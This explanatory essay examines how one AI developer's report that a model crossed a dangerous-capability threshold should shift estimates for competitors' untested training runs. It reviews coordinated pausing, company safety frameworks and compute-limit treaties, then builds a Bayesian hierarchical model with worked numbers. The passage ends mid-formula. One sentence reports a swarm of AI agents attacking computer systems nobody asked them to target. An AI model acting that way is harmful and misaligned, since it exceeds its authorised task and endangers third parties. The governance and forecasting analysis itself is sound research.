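# What one AI model's crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold says about untested training runs

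## The question one threshold crossing raises about other training runs

Modern AI models get their abilities from a training run, in which a developer passes huge amounts of data through a program and adjusts billions of its internal numbers until it performs well. A training run includes the first large stage and all the tuning that follows. Developers measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally produces a more capable model. But developers don't program in the individual abilities, so they find out what a model can do mostly by testing it. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon.

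A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which testers judge a model able to help cause severe harm. A crossing is a finding that a model has reached that level. Suppose one developer reports a crossing while several others have untested runs of about the same size. The report is direct evidence about the first developer's model and may also be evidence about the others, but it is hard to work out how much.

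Training runs of similar size are easy to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training compute of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They also guess that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Two models trained with equal compute aren't necessarily equally capable, since data and methods differ, but the similarity is enough to make people ask whether the second model has also crossed a threshold that the first has crossed.

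### What a test can establish, and which runs go without one

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a primer on capability thresholds with weapons advice as its running example. The ideal experiment would give determined people with no relevant training basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, and a laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which comes closer to it, is slow and expensive. Most testers at the time therefore used question sets that are easier than the real task.

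A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't do the harder, dangerous task, but a model that does well might not be able to do it either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses Luca Righetti's argument that answering questions about biology is some way short of helping a novice build a weapon. A crossing is therefore "demonstrated" if the test shows the ability, and only "not ruled out" if the tester can't show that the ability is absent. A "not ruled out" crossing is weaker evidence about the tested model, and so about other developers' models too.

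An untested run is one that has had no test for the ability in question, and it can be at any of three stages:

- A planned run is a budget, a design and a claim on some chips. There is no model to test, and the developer can still change the run's size or date.
- A run under way has produced partly trained versions. The developer can test those, but a reassuring result may go out of date as training continues.
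- A finished run has produced a complete model that somebody could test now and hasn't. The company may be using it internally, or may never have set up this particular test.

Anyone making a decision about a planned training run has to rely on inference, whether from trends, earlier models or a competitor's recent result, because there is no model to test yet. Once a model is finished, an inference from another company's result is needed only until someone runs the test.

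People in the industry already reason this way about accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should "act as if" a recent OpenAI incident had happened to it. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident was misbehaviour and involved no capability threshold, but the inference from one company's model to everyone's is the same. As a reason, Amodei cited similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

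### Coordinated pausing

The most explicit proposal for acting on one developer's test result comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model crosses the danger threshold, its developer stops training and tuning it, holds back its release, and does the same for its own similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research.
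3. Other developers hear of the result, from the first developer or through a third party such as a shared auditor or regulator. They then pause the development and release of their own similar models.
4. During the pause the first developer contains the model, works out why it crossed, and adds safeguards. The others take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be set higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

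Step three requires an inference, because the second developer stops work in response to a test on a model it didn't build. The instruction applies only to "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett suggest that models can be similar in architecture, size, training data or compute, "to name just a few criteria". They propose no measure of similarity and no cut-off, and call this an open question that needs more research.

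The scheme's scope depends on how "similar" is read. A narrow reading might cover no other company's models, since no two companies use the same data and recipe, while a broad one covers every large run in the world and turns the scheme into the general moratorium it was meant to improve on. The scheme's definition of a frontier model, which is borrowed, makes the word harder to apply. It requires a model to be near the top in capability and also different from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities, so the scheme covers the models that are least like any others.

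The paper justifies step three in a single sentence, which says that one might expect similar capabilities to emerge in similar models. That seems plausible, but the paper acknowledges that the scheme is new and that there is no empirical evidence yet for its claimed benefits. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that AI labs should pause development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The survey is less helpful than it looks, because that wording doesn't specify whether the capabilities have to be in the lab's own model.

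Similarity between training runs can be defined in terms of probability instead of a list of shared features. Two runs are similar if they are close enough in compute, date and method that a result from one should change what people expect of the other. Similarity is then a matter of degree, and data can help show how similar two runs are.

What should trigger a pause was still unsettled in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic argued for a pause, provided that several leading labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". Lawfare quotes the company as saying that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it". By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and asking for audits and limits on speed instead.

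### Rules that do without the inference

Company safety frameworks mostly avoid the problem because they apply to one model at a time. The Carnegie primer gives their general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023 and that eleven other companies have followed. The requirement applies when a company finds the capability in its own model, not when a competitor's model crosses the threshold.

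An odd exception in the second version of Anthropic's framework let the company lower its own safeguards if it judged that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might well have had to make that judgment before anyone had tested the competitor's model, so a guess about another developer's training run could have justified weaker safeguards at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version and dropped its commitment to pause.

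Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also made the rewrite because a company has an incentive not to declare a crossing if doing so brings on expensive safeguards or a pause. For outsiders, silence from the other developers is therefore poor evidence that their models are below the threshold.

Treaty drafts limit compute instead. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector would determine whether a run is legal by counting operations, without having to estimate what the resulting model could do. A test result from another company would not affect that decision.

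Anyone setting a compute limit has to estimate which training runs would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set their limit low. They add that better algorithms and data keep increasing what a model can do with a given amount of training compute. Other proposals start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, and many of them use compute only as a first filter before tests of the individual model decide. If a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold after a run of known size, negotiators would surely want to revisit their limit. Changing the limit on that basis would write into law a single inference from one run to all the others.

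### Reasons for and against acting before a test

The main reason not to wait for other developers' test results is that their models could do harm in the meantime. A model can do harm before its release if staff use it internally or if someone leaks or steals it. Good tests take time, and Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip them under pressure to release. If five companies' models have the dangerous capability and only one company has tested for it, the other four models remain dangerous during the wait, possibly without anyone knowing.

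However, a single result may be very weak evidence about other developers' models. The first developer may have used data or methods that nobody else has, or the test may have been wrong. Besides the lost work, a needless pause will make people take the next warning less seriously, which Alaga and Schuett list among the possible harms of their own scheme. They also worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, in which case the crossing would be evidence of the company's commercial strategy but not of what its competitors' models can do.

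Whether to stop a run depends on the probabilities, these costs, and the law. But both sides rely on some estimate of how much one crossing reveals about another run, and that estimate can be made without settling the questions of cost or law.

### Updating on a crossing

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

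posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose developer A's model has just crossed the threshold, and developer B has an untested run of similar size. Before A's crossing, an observer gave B's run a 20% chance of being above the threshold, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer thinks A's crossing is three times as likely if B's run is above the threshold as if it is below, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

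Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 situations like this one, B's run would be above the threshold in 20, and A would cross in 12 of those (60%). B's run would be below the threshold in the other 80, and A would cross in 16 of those (20%). The ratio of these rates is 3. A would therefore cross in 28 situations, and B's run would be above the threshold in 12 of them, or 43%.

These numbers are invented, and the likelihood ratio is the one that needs justification. If A's and B's results were unrelated, the ratio would be 1, and the observer's estimate should stay at 20%. The reasons the ratio could be larger depend on why A's model crossed the threshold, and there are three broad explanations.

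The whole field may have reached this level. Developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool and read the same papers, so an ability that appears in one company's model may soon appear in everyone's, or may already be there. Or A may be ahead, with better data or a method that others lack. Or the crossing may be a fluke, either because this particular run came out unusually well or because the test overstated the model's ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that a model can score well on a test by repeating memorised answers to similar tasks that it saw in training.

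Only the field-wide explanation raises the probability that B's run is above the threshold. If A's lead or a fluke accounts for the whole crossing, that probability stays the same. An observer might arrive at 43% by giving the field-wide explanation a 50% chance and putting the probability for B at 66% if that explanation is right and 20% otherwise. If the explanation's chance were only 10%, the result would be about 25%, slightly above the original 20%. In practice the explanations mix. A model can cross the threshold partly because the whole field has improved and partly because its developer is good and got lucky. A probability model can account for this by giving each contribution a size.

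Alaga and Schuett start from the observation that new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models grow. How much one crossing reveals about other runs depends on whether an ability emerges at the same scale in each. If that scale is hard to predict but roughly the same for every developer, one crossing resolves most of the uncertainty for all of them. If it varies from run to run, because of luck in training or details of the recipe, A's crossing leaves B's run nearly as uncertain as before.

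## A probability model linking one developer's run to another's

Medical statisticians often have to predict the result of one trial of a drug from an earlier one, which is much like predicting developer B's run from developer A's crossing. They usually use a hierarchical model, which treats each case as a departure from a common level and assigns a separate size to each source of departure.

### The parts of a test score

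We can measure capability in months of progress, where one month is the gain that the best models make in a month on the recent trend. With the threshold at zero, a model at −5 is five months short of it and a model at +1 is one month past it.

The true capability that a run produces has three parts:

true capability = shared level + developer effect + run effect

The shared level is the capability that a typical developer would reach with that amount of compute at that date. The developer effect is how far one developer's models stand above or below the shared level as a rule, perhaps because the company has better data or better engineers. The run effect is whatever remains, such as a lucky choice of settings in that one run. A test then adds noise of its own:

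test score = true capability + measurement error

The model describes the uncertainty about each of these quantities before the test with a normal distribution, the bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within one standard deviation of the expected value. The standard deviations are s for the shared level, d for the developer effect, r for the run effect and m for the measurement error. The last three quantities have an expected value of zero, and the basic model assumes that all four are independent.

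The letters d and r describe real differences between companies and between runs. The shared level is a single number for all comparable runs, so s instead measures how poorly an observer knows where that number lies relative to the threshold. Some of this ignorance is about how fast the field is moving, and some is about the threshold itself, since nobody can be sure in advance how good at biology a model must be before it can coach an amateur. Both belong in s because a different value for either would put every developer closer to the threshold, or every developer further from it.

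Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fit an equation of almost this form to 809 language models. They attribute each model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark to its training compute, release period and developer, and assign the remainder to the individual model. Compute and release period together correspond to the shared level. The remainder mixes the run effect with measurement error. They point out that it may also contain innovations a company made partway through the period studied, because the equation gives each company one constant effect. A prediction of the company's next run should count such an innovation as part of the developer effect, since the company will presumably use it again.

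### The update fraction

Suppose developer A's run has a test score and developer B has a comparable run that nobody has tested. The surprise is A's score minus the score the observer expected. Part of this surprise should carry over to B, and the probability model determines how much.

Independent uncertainties add up in squares, so the variance of A's score (the square of its standard deviation) is s² + d² + r² + m². A's score and B's true capability have only the shared level in common. Their covariance, which measures how far the two tend to move together, is therefore s². When two quantities have a joint normal distribution, learning one of them shifts the expected value of the other by the surprise times the covariance, divided by the variance. For another developer's run, this gives an update fraction of

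k = s² / (s² + d² + r² + m²)

and a new estimate of

B's expected capability after the test = B's expected capability before it + k × (A's score − A's expected score)

So k is the proportion of the variance in A's score that comes from the shared level. The other three terms, which cover A's lead and the flukes, appear only in the denominator.

B's uncertainty shrinks as well. Its variance was s² + d² + r² before the test, and afterwards it is

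s² + d² + r² − k·s²

Even if we knew the shared level exactly, the variance for B's run would still be d² + r², because A's test involves neither B's developer effect nor B's run effect. Lindley and Smith (1972) derived the general result behind these formulas in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, for normal models with several levels and any number of observations.

A's own next run shares A's developer effect as well as the shared level, so the numerator of its update fraction is s² + d². If the developer effects of A and B have a correlation of c, because the two companies use similar methods, the numerator for B is s² + c·d². At c = 0 this gives the basic formula, and at c = 1 it gives the same numerator as for A's own next run. In every case, the variance falls by the update fraction times its numerator.

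Including c is useful only when some pairs of developers are closer than others. For example, a company that trains its model on the outputs of A's model probably has a higher c with A than a company that doesn't. If c were the same for every pair, it would add nothing to the model, because the shared level could include the common part of everyone's methods.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An observer expects the shared level to be 5 months short of the threshold, with s = 4, d = 3, r = 2 and m = 2. A's model then scores 1 month above the threshold, 6 months higher than expected.

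The squares are 16, 9, 4 and 4. They add up to 33, so k is 16/33, or 0.48. Of the 6 months of surprise, the model attributes 2.9 to the shared level, 1.6 to A's developer effect, and 0.7 each to A's run effect and to the test. Only the 2.9 months carry over to B, raising its expected capability from −5 to −2.1.

Before the test, B's capability had a standard deviation of √29, or 5.4 months. The threshold was 0.93 standard deviations above B's expected level, so under a normal distribution B's run had an 18% chance of being above it. After the test, the variance is 21.2 and the standard deviation is 4.6 months. The threshold is now 0.45 standard deviations above B's updated expected level, and the chance is 33%. The odds have risen from about 1:4.7 to about 1:2.1, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. An observer can calculate this ratio from the model instead of guessing it, but still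 has to choose s, d, r and m.

A's own model isn't certain to be above the threshold either. The test has an error of about 2 months and the observer expected a much lower score, so the best estimate of the model's true capability is only 0.3 months past the threshold, and the chance that it is above is 56%. A's next run has a 44% chance of being above the threshold if it is no larger or later than the one A just tested.

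The table shows how changing one assumption affects the probability of being above the threshold. A's score is 1 month above the threshold in every row.

| Untested run | Change from the base case | Update fraction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's | None | 0.48 | 18% | 33% |
| A's own next run | None | 0.76 | 18% | 44% |
| Another developer's | Methods correlate, c = 0.5 | 0.62 | 18% | 38% |
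| Another developer's | A further 6 months behind | 0.48 | 2% | 4% |
| Another developer's | Developers differ more, d = 8 | 0.18 | 29% | 33% |
| Another developer's | Shared level well known, s = 1 | 0.06 | 9% | 11% |
| A's own next run | Shared level well known, s = 1 | 0.56 | 9% | 28% |

If observers already know that a rival is 6 months further behind than B, their estimate of its level rises by the same 2.9 months as B's. The chance that its run is above the threshold also roughly doubles, but only to 4%, because its expected level is still 8 months below the threshold. Anyone told that a crossing has doubled the risk at another company therefore needs to know the starting probability to judge how large the risk is.

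The last column of the row with d = 8 again shows 33%, which surprised me less than it might surprise someone who reads only that column.

Twenty-nine of those 33 points were there before the test. If developers differ widely, some are probably already far above the shared level, so an observer who believes they differ widely should start out more worried about B and hardly react to A's result. Röver and Friede (2018) make the same point about medical studies in *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*. When the spread between studies is large, one study's estimate gives very little information about another's true effect.

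Testing A's model more accurately changes B's probability only slightly. With no measurement error, k rises from 0.48 to 0.55 and B's probability from 33% to 35%, because the differences between developers and between runs remain. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, give a medical example in which researchers planning a new trial of a heart failure drug wanted to use the result of an earlier trial with 3,445 patients. Under a plausible assumption about how much trials differ, the earlier trial provided only about 399 patients' worth of data for predicting the effect in the new one.

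### When the shared level is well known

Suppose forecasters have tracked this ability through many earlier models, and s is only 1 month. The shared level is then very unlikely to be 6 months higher than they thought, so the model attributes only 0.3 months of A's 6-month surprise to it, with 3.0 attributed to A's developer effect and 1.3 each to the run and the test. B's probability rises only from 9% to 11%, but the probability for A's own next run rises from 9% to 28%.

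If the ability is new and nobody knows how hard it is to reach, s is large and A's score changes B's probability more. With s = 8, the score raises that probability from 28% to 48%.

A low update fraction means that A's result adds little to what the observer already believed about B's run. It isn't a reason to think B's run is safe, because the observer may already have believed it was over the threshold. With s = 1 and an expected shared level 2 months above the threshold, B's run would have a 70% chance of being above it before any testing.

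Each result also makes the next one less informative. In the base case, A's score reduces the uncertainty about the shared level from 4 months to 2.9, so the update fraction for a second developer's result is 0.33 instead of 0.48. If that developer's model also scores 1 month above the threshold, the probability for a third developer's run rises from 33% to 40%. If it scores 5 months below the threshold, as everyone originally expected, the probability falls to 24%.

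All of this takes s as given. A score far outside the expected range should also make an observer doubt the value of s.

### Whether the runs are exchangeable

The model treats comparable runs from different developers symmetrically. If someone swapped the names of A and B before the test, the observer's expectations would stay the same. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Lindley and Smith, who took the idea from Bruno de Finetti, define it to mean that reordering the labels leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

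Exchangeability also justifies the shared level. Lindley and Smith cite a theorem showing that if quantities are exchangeable however many of them there are, their distribution must be a mixture, which means they are independent once some common unknown is known. The shared level is that unknown. The theorem doesn't determine how uncertain it is, and the bell curves are a further assumption. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so assuming exchangeability for any number of them is an idealisation.

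Runs differ in compute and date, so both go into each run's expected level, and only the deviations from that level have to be exchangeable. Adjusting for date alone is not enough. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracts the factor that accounts for most of what a set of benchmarks have in common, and finds that release date explains about half of the variation in it (R² = 0.505). The other half must come from compute, developers, individual runs and noise.

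Mertens and colleagues also adjust for compute, then check for one pattern that might remain. They ask whether developers that build larger models get more or less performance out of a given amount of compute. The estimate suggests they get less, but it is too imprecise to rule out no difference. This is weak support for exchangeability, because the check could easily have missed a real pattern of moderate size.

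A more basic objection is that observers know too much about these companies to regard them as interchangeable. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised the same objection about schools in 1972, in the discussion of Lindley and Smith's paper. Because records show that schools differ widely, he doubted that an exchangeable prior was "practically realistic". Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne was wrong to think "exchangeable" meant "identical". A hierarchical model allows schools to differ by any amount, and the analyst can enter any known difference, such as a school's past results, as a predictor. For the rival that is a further 6 months behind, the analyst includes the known lag in its expected level and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

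I think Gelman's reply works for differences that the observer knows about.

 

Some differences are between whole groups. Lindley and Smith describe a field trial in which some crop varieties are controls and the others are experimental. They would treat varieties as exchangeable within each group, but not across the two groups. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, calls the general idea partial exchangeability. The model for training runs already includes one version of it, because two runs by the same developer have more in common than two runs by different developers. An observer could add another by separating companies that develop their own methods from companies that mostly copy, and giving each group its own expected level and its own d.

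Differences that the observer doesn't know about are harder to deal with. A commenter on Gelman's post objects that exchangeability leaves no room for structure the analyst didn't know about before seeing the data, and that whatever the data show, the analyst can then drop the assumption only by abandoning the model. Suppose A had secretly trained its model on a large collection of virology data that no other company has. An outsider would apply the usual update fraction to B and overestimate B's run. The outsider's d should be wide enough to allow for such secrets, but it is hard to know how wide that is.

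Another commenter on the same post describes exchangeability as a choice about which information to use. To someone who knows only that a medical trial is in a database, it is exchangeable with every other trial there. Once that person learns that it is an early-stage trial, it is exchangeable only with other early-stage trials. In the same way, A's engineers and an outsider can draw different conclusions about B's run from the same test result without either making a mistake. The engineers know about the virology data, so they should think B's run is much less likely to cross the threshold than the outsider does.

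The update fraction provides the measure of similarity that Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme lacks, but someone still has to judge which differences between two runs matter. *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1993) argues that judgments of similarity are more basic than judgments of probability and underlie all statistical work. On that view, no formula could replace the judgment, but the model makes it explicit enough for others to dispute.

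### Inference from a single result

A sceptic might say that one observation can't support any conclusion about a population. One developer's score contains no information about how much developers differ, so it would look the same whether A was typical or exceptional. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) similarly notes that with only one study, nobody can separate the variation between studies from the error within that study.

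They took the missing information from 1,635 meta-analyses covering 18,368 medical trials, which they used to estimate how large treatment effects usually are and how much those effects usually vary between trials of the same treatment. These estimates served as the prior for interpreting a single trial. In one example, a trial finds an effect of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.7. If the prior includes only the information about variation between trials, the estimate of the average effect across similar trials is also 0.7, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.2. Adding the information about the size of effects lowers the estimate to 0.17, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.0.

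They checked the method on a simulated copy of the database, in which they knew the true effects. It cut the mean squared error for the average effect by more than half compared with using each trial's estimate unadjusted. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 93% of the time, against 82% for the usual intervals, which ignore variation between trials. So inference from one result can work well when the prior rests on many similar cases. For AI, benchmark scores from many developers could replace the medical database if dangerous abilities vary between developers about as much as ordinary ones do. That may not hold, because some companies may deliberately remove dangerous material from their training data.

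The answer depends on the prior, and an observer can't avoid this by having no prior view of the shared level. That amounts to making s infinite, which isn't a neutral choice because it treats a shared level decades away from the threshold as no less plausible than one a few months away. The update fraction is then 1, and the whole surprise carries over. Röver and Friede's 2025 paper derives the corresponding result for medical studies, where the best prediction for a new study is the result of the old one, with a wide margin of error. With the example's values for d, r and m, B's expected capability would be 1 month above the threshold, with a 57% probability of being above it. The same score from A therefore leads to a probability of 11%, 33%, 48% or 57% for B, depending on whether s is 1, 4, 8 or infinite, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

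The assumed spread between cases matters just as much. Röver and Friede show this with an example from a rare kidney disease, where researchers used an observational study of 70 patients to support a small randomised trial. For predicting the effect in the trial, the 70 patients counted as about 46 if the assumed spread between studies was small, 27 if it was medium and 13 if it was large.

The origin of life is a much harder case of the same kind. Many people have concluded that life must arise easily because it appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested how much this conclusion depends on the prior by trying three priors for the rate at which life arises. A prior uniform in the rate, up to a maximum, implied that life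 arises easily, while one uniform in the inverse of the rate implied that it rarely does, and in both cases the posterior was almost a copy of the prior. The evidence noticeably changed the result only when the prior was uniform in the logarithm of the rate. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, also found that the prior had more influence than the single fact that life exists here. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, used a prior designed to be objective and found that the evidence favours life being common by a factor of more than 3, but only for planets with conditions like those of the early Earth.

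Observers of AI are in a position closer to that of the medical statisticians, who have one trial of the drug in question and thousands of trials of other drugs. The observers have years of scores from many developers, though mostly on harmless abilities, and they can often get a second observation by testing B's model. Astrobiologists have less to work with, because they have only one inhabited planet and cannot yet measure how much planets differ.

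## Crossing margin, partial reports and outliers

In the worked example, developer A's model scored 1 month above the threshold. If it had scored 7 months above, the surprise would have been 12 months instead of 6. With an update fraction of 0.48, developer B's expected capability would then rise by 5.8 months, from 5 months below the threshold to 0.8 months above it. Its standard deviation would still be 4.6 months, because in a normal model the uncertainty left after a test doesn't depend on the score. B's run would have a 57% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 33% when A's model scored 1 month above.

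A's own next run moves further. It inherits 9.1 of the 12 months, which puts it 4.1 months above the threshold with a standard deviation of 3.2, and its chance of being above is 90% instead of 44%. The model that A tested, which had a 56% chance after the narrow crossing, is now almost certainly above. Even with the wide margin, B's chance is close to 50%.

### A report with no score

A company may announce only that its model crossed the threshold. The observer then has to average over all the scores that A might have had:

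P(B above, given that A crossed) = P(B above and A crossed) / P(A crossed)

Before the test, the observer expected A's score to be −5 months, with a standard deviation of √33, or 5.7 months, so the chance of a crossing was 19.2%. B's run had a 17.7% chance of being above the threshold. The correlation between A's score and B's capability is their covariance divided by the two standard deviations, 16/√(33 × 29), or 0.52. If both are normally distributed with that correlation, the chance that both are above the threshold is 7.9%, compared with 3.4% if they were unrelated. The chance that B's run is above the threshold given that A's score crossed it is therefore 7.9/19.2, or 41%.

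In odds terms, the same result is a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, because A crosses in 45% of the cases where B's run is above the threshold and in 14% of the cases where it is below.

Learning only that A crossed the threshold raises B's probability of crossing to 41%, while learning that A crossed by 1 month raises it only to 33%. The less specific report has the larger effect because it leaves open a margin of 5 or 10 months. The average margin among all crossings in this example is 3.2 months, and a report with no margin raises B's probability about as much as a known margin of that size. If A later publishes a score 1 month above the threshold, the observer should become less worried about B.

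This gives a company reason to publish the score if the crossing was narrow and to omit it if the crossing was wide. An observer who suspects this motive should put B somewhat higher than 41%.

Suppose instead that the tester allows for error by reporting a crossing as "not ruled out" whenever the score is above a line set 2 months below the threshold. Before any test, the chance that A will trigger this report is now 30%, and the report raises B's chance of crossing only to 35%.

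### When a larger margin means less for other developers

If all the distributions are bell curves, the update fraction is the same for every score, however extreme. If A's model scored 19 months above the threshold, B's chance of crossing it would be 93%. But that score is more than four standard deviations from what the observer expected, so the observer should doubt the assumptions. A may have found a method that nobody else has.

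A simple way to allow for this is to draw the developer effect from one of two bell curves. In 19 cases out of 20, the curve has a standard deviation of 2 months. In the remaining case, a breakthrough, it has a standard deviation of 10 months. The overall standard deviation is still about 3 months, as in the original example, but the distribution is heavy-tailed, which means very large leads are much more common than under a single bell curve.

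The third column of the table shows how this changes B. In the last column, the rare large departures occur at the shared level instead. The standard deviation at that level is now 3 months in 19 cases out of 20 and 12 months in the other, or about 4 months overall. All other quantities keep their original values.

| A's margin | All bell curves | Rare breakthroughs by single developers | Rare jumps in the shared level |
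|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| 1 month | 33% | 34% | 26% |
| 7 months | 57% | 61% | 50% |
| 13 months | 79% | 48% | 91% |
| 19 months | 93% | 36% | Over 99% |

With rare breakthroughs, B's chance peaks at about 63%, when A's margin is around 9 months, and then falls. The update fraction is 0.57 if A is an ordinary developer and 0.13 if it has had a breakthrough, so B's chance depends on how likely a breakthrough is given A's score. That likelihood is 15% at a margin of 7 months, 69% at 13 months and 99% at 19 months, by which point the score is mostly evidence about A. The chance for A's own next run keeps rising as the margin grows.

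*Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces this problem to de Finetti, who observed in 1961 that one outlier can badly distort a conclusion that rests on normal distributions. In 1968, Lindley suggested heavy-tailed distributions as the remedy. Dawid found conditions in 1973 under which a Bayesian analysis completely ignores an outlier that is far enough away, and O'Hagan found conditions in 1979 that are easier to check.

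Their results concern an unknown location, which here is the shared level. If A's score has heavy tails around that level and the observer's prior for the level has light tails, a sufficiently extreme score leaves the prior unchanged. Two bell curves approximate this only over a limited range, and beyond a margin of about 20 months, B's chance in the third column would start to rise slowly again. With a heavy-tailed developer effect, such as one that follows Student's t distribution, B's chance would fall back to its starting value.

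O'Hagan later used the name "credence" for how fast a distribution's tails shrink, which is the property that matters here. Variances determine how much weight two sources of information get when they roughly agree, but when they conflict badly, the result follows the one with the lighter tails. In the table, the columns have nearly the same standard deviations, yet they give B anything from 36% to over 99% after a margin of 19 months.

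So an observer who sees a huge margin has to judge whether surprises of that size usually come from one company or from the whole field. A secret training method would be specific to the company, while a threshold that is much easier to reach than expected would affect the whole field. An extreme score can also come from a faulty test. If the heavy tails are in the measurement error, the observer should change even the forecast for A's own next run very little.

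Andrade and O'Hagan show that when several observations agree, their credences add up, which makes the group much harder to dismiss than any one of them. Suppose a second developer also scores 13 months above the threshold. Explaining both scores by breakthroughs would take two rare events, so a higher shared level becomes the better explanation. The chance that a third developer's run crosses the threshold rises from 48% to 94% in the rare-breakthrough model and from 79% to 94% in the bell-curve model, which closes the 31-point gap between their estimates.

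Even an outlier that the observer attributes entirely to A should have some effect on beliefs about B. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that when the unknown is a scale, meaning how widely values spread, heavy tails lead to only partial rejection of an extreme observation, which still shifts belief towards a wider spread. After seeing A so far ahead, an observer should think that developers differ more than previously assumed. That makes B's run a little more likely to be far from the shared level, whether above or below it.

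These theorems cover simple cases. O'Hagan and Pericchi review them in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and warn that they don't begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. The probability model for training runs is simple enough for the basic result to apply, but a forecaster who added trends, several abilities and correlated developers would have to check by simulation which source the model discounts when sources conflict.

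### The first model to cross

So far we have treated A as a developer that happened to run a test. In practice, people hear about A because its model crossed the threshold, and the first model to cross is likely to have been lucky.

*Optimizer's curse* describes a case from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so picking the option that looks best introduces a bias.

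With five developers in the running example, the highest score will on average be 4.8 months above the shared level. Of this, 2.5 months come from the top scorer's developer effect, 1.1 from luck in the training run and 1.1 from luck in the test. Even if the shared level is exactly where the observer expected, 5 months below the threshold, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the five scores above the threshold, compared with 11% for one developer named in advance.

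In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used public leaderboards to estimate how much the choice of test questions inflates the leading model's score. They repeatedly drew random subsets of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each subset, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. They then rescaled this gap to account for the smaller number of tasks in each subset.

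On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks that 173 models had attempted, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation in that score was 0.9 percentage points. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. As a check, the leader was chosen on half of the tasks and scored on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points without the correction for inflation and 0.73 points with it.

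An inflation of 0.9 points matters when a model crosses the threshold by a similarly small margin. The inflation comes from having a limited number of tasks, so keeping the questions private wouldn't remove it. Under the simplest assumptions, halving it requires four times as many tasks. The method also can't detect a lucky training run, since that luck is present in every subset of the questions. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges the same bias in its dates for when models first reached given scores.

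### What to correct for when only the best score is public

An observer who knows every developer's score doesn't need a separate correction for luck. If a second developer scores 5 months short, the chance for an untested rival falls from 33% to 24%, as in the earlier calculation. If four developers score 5 months short, it falls to 16%, slightly below its starting value of 18%. The low scores reduce the estimate of the shared level, so more of A's result is attributed to A itself.

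If only the highest score is public, the likelihood has to be that of a maximum. With n developers tested, the probability density of a highest score x, given a shared level L, is

n × f(x − L) × F(x − L)ⁿ⁻¹

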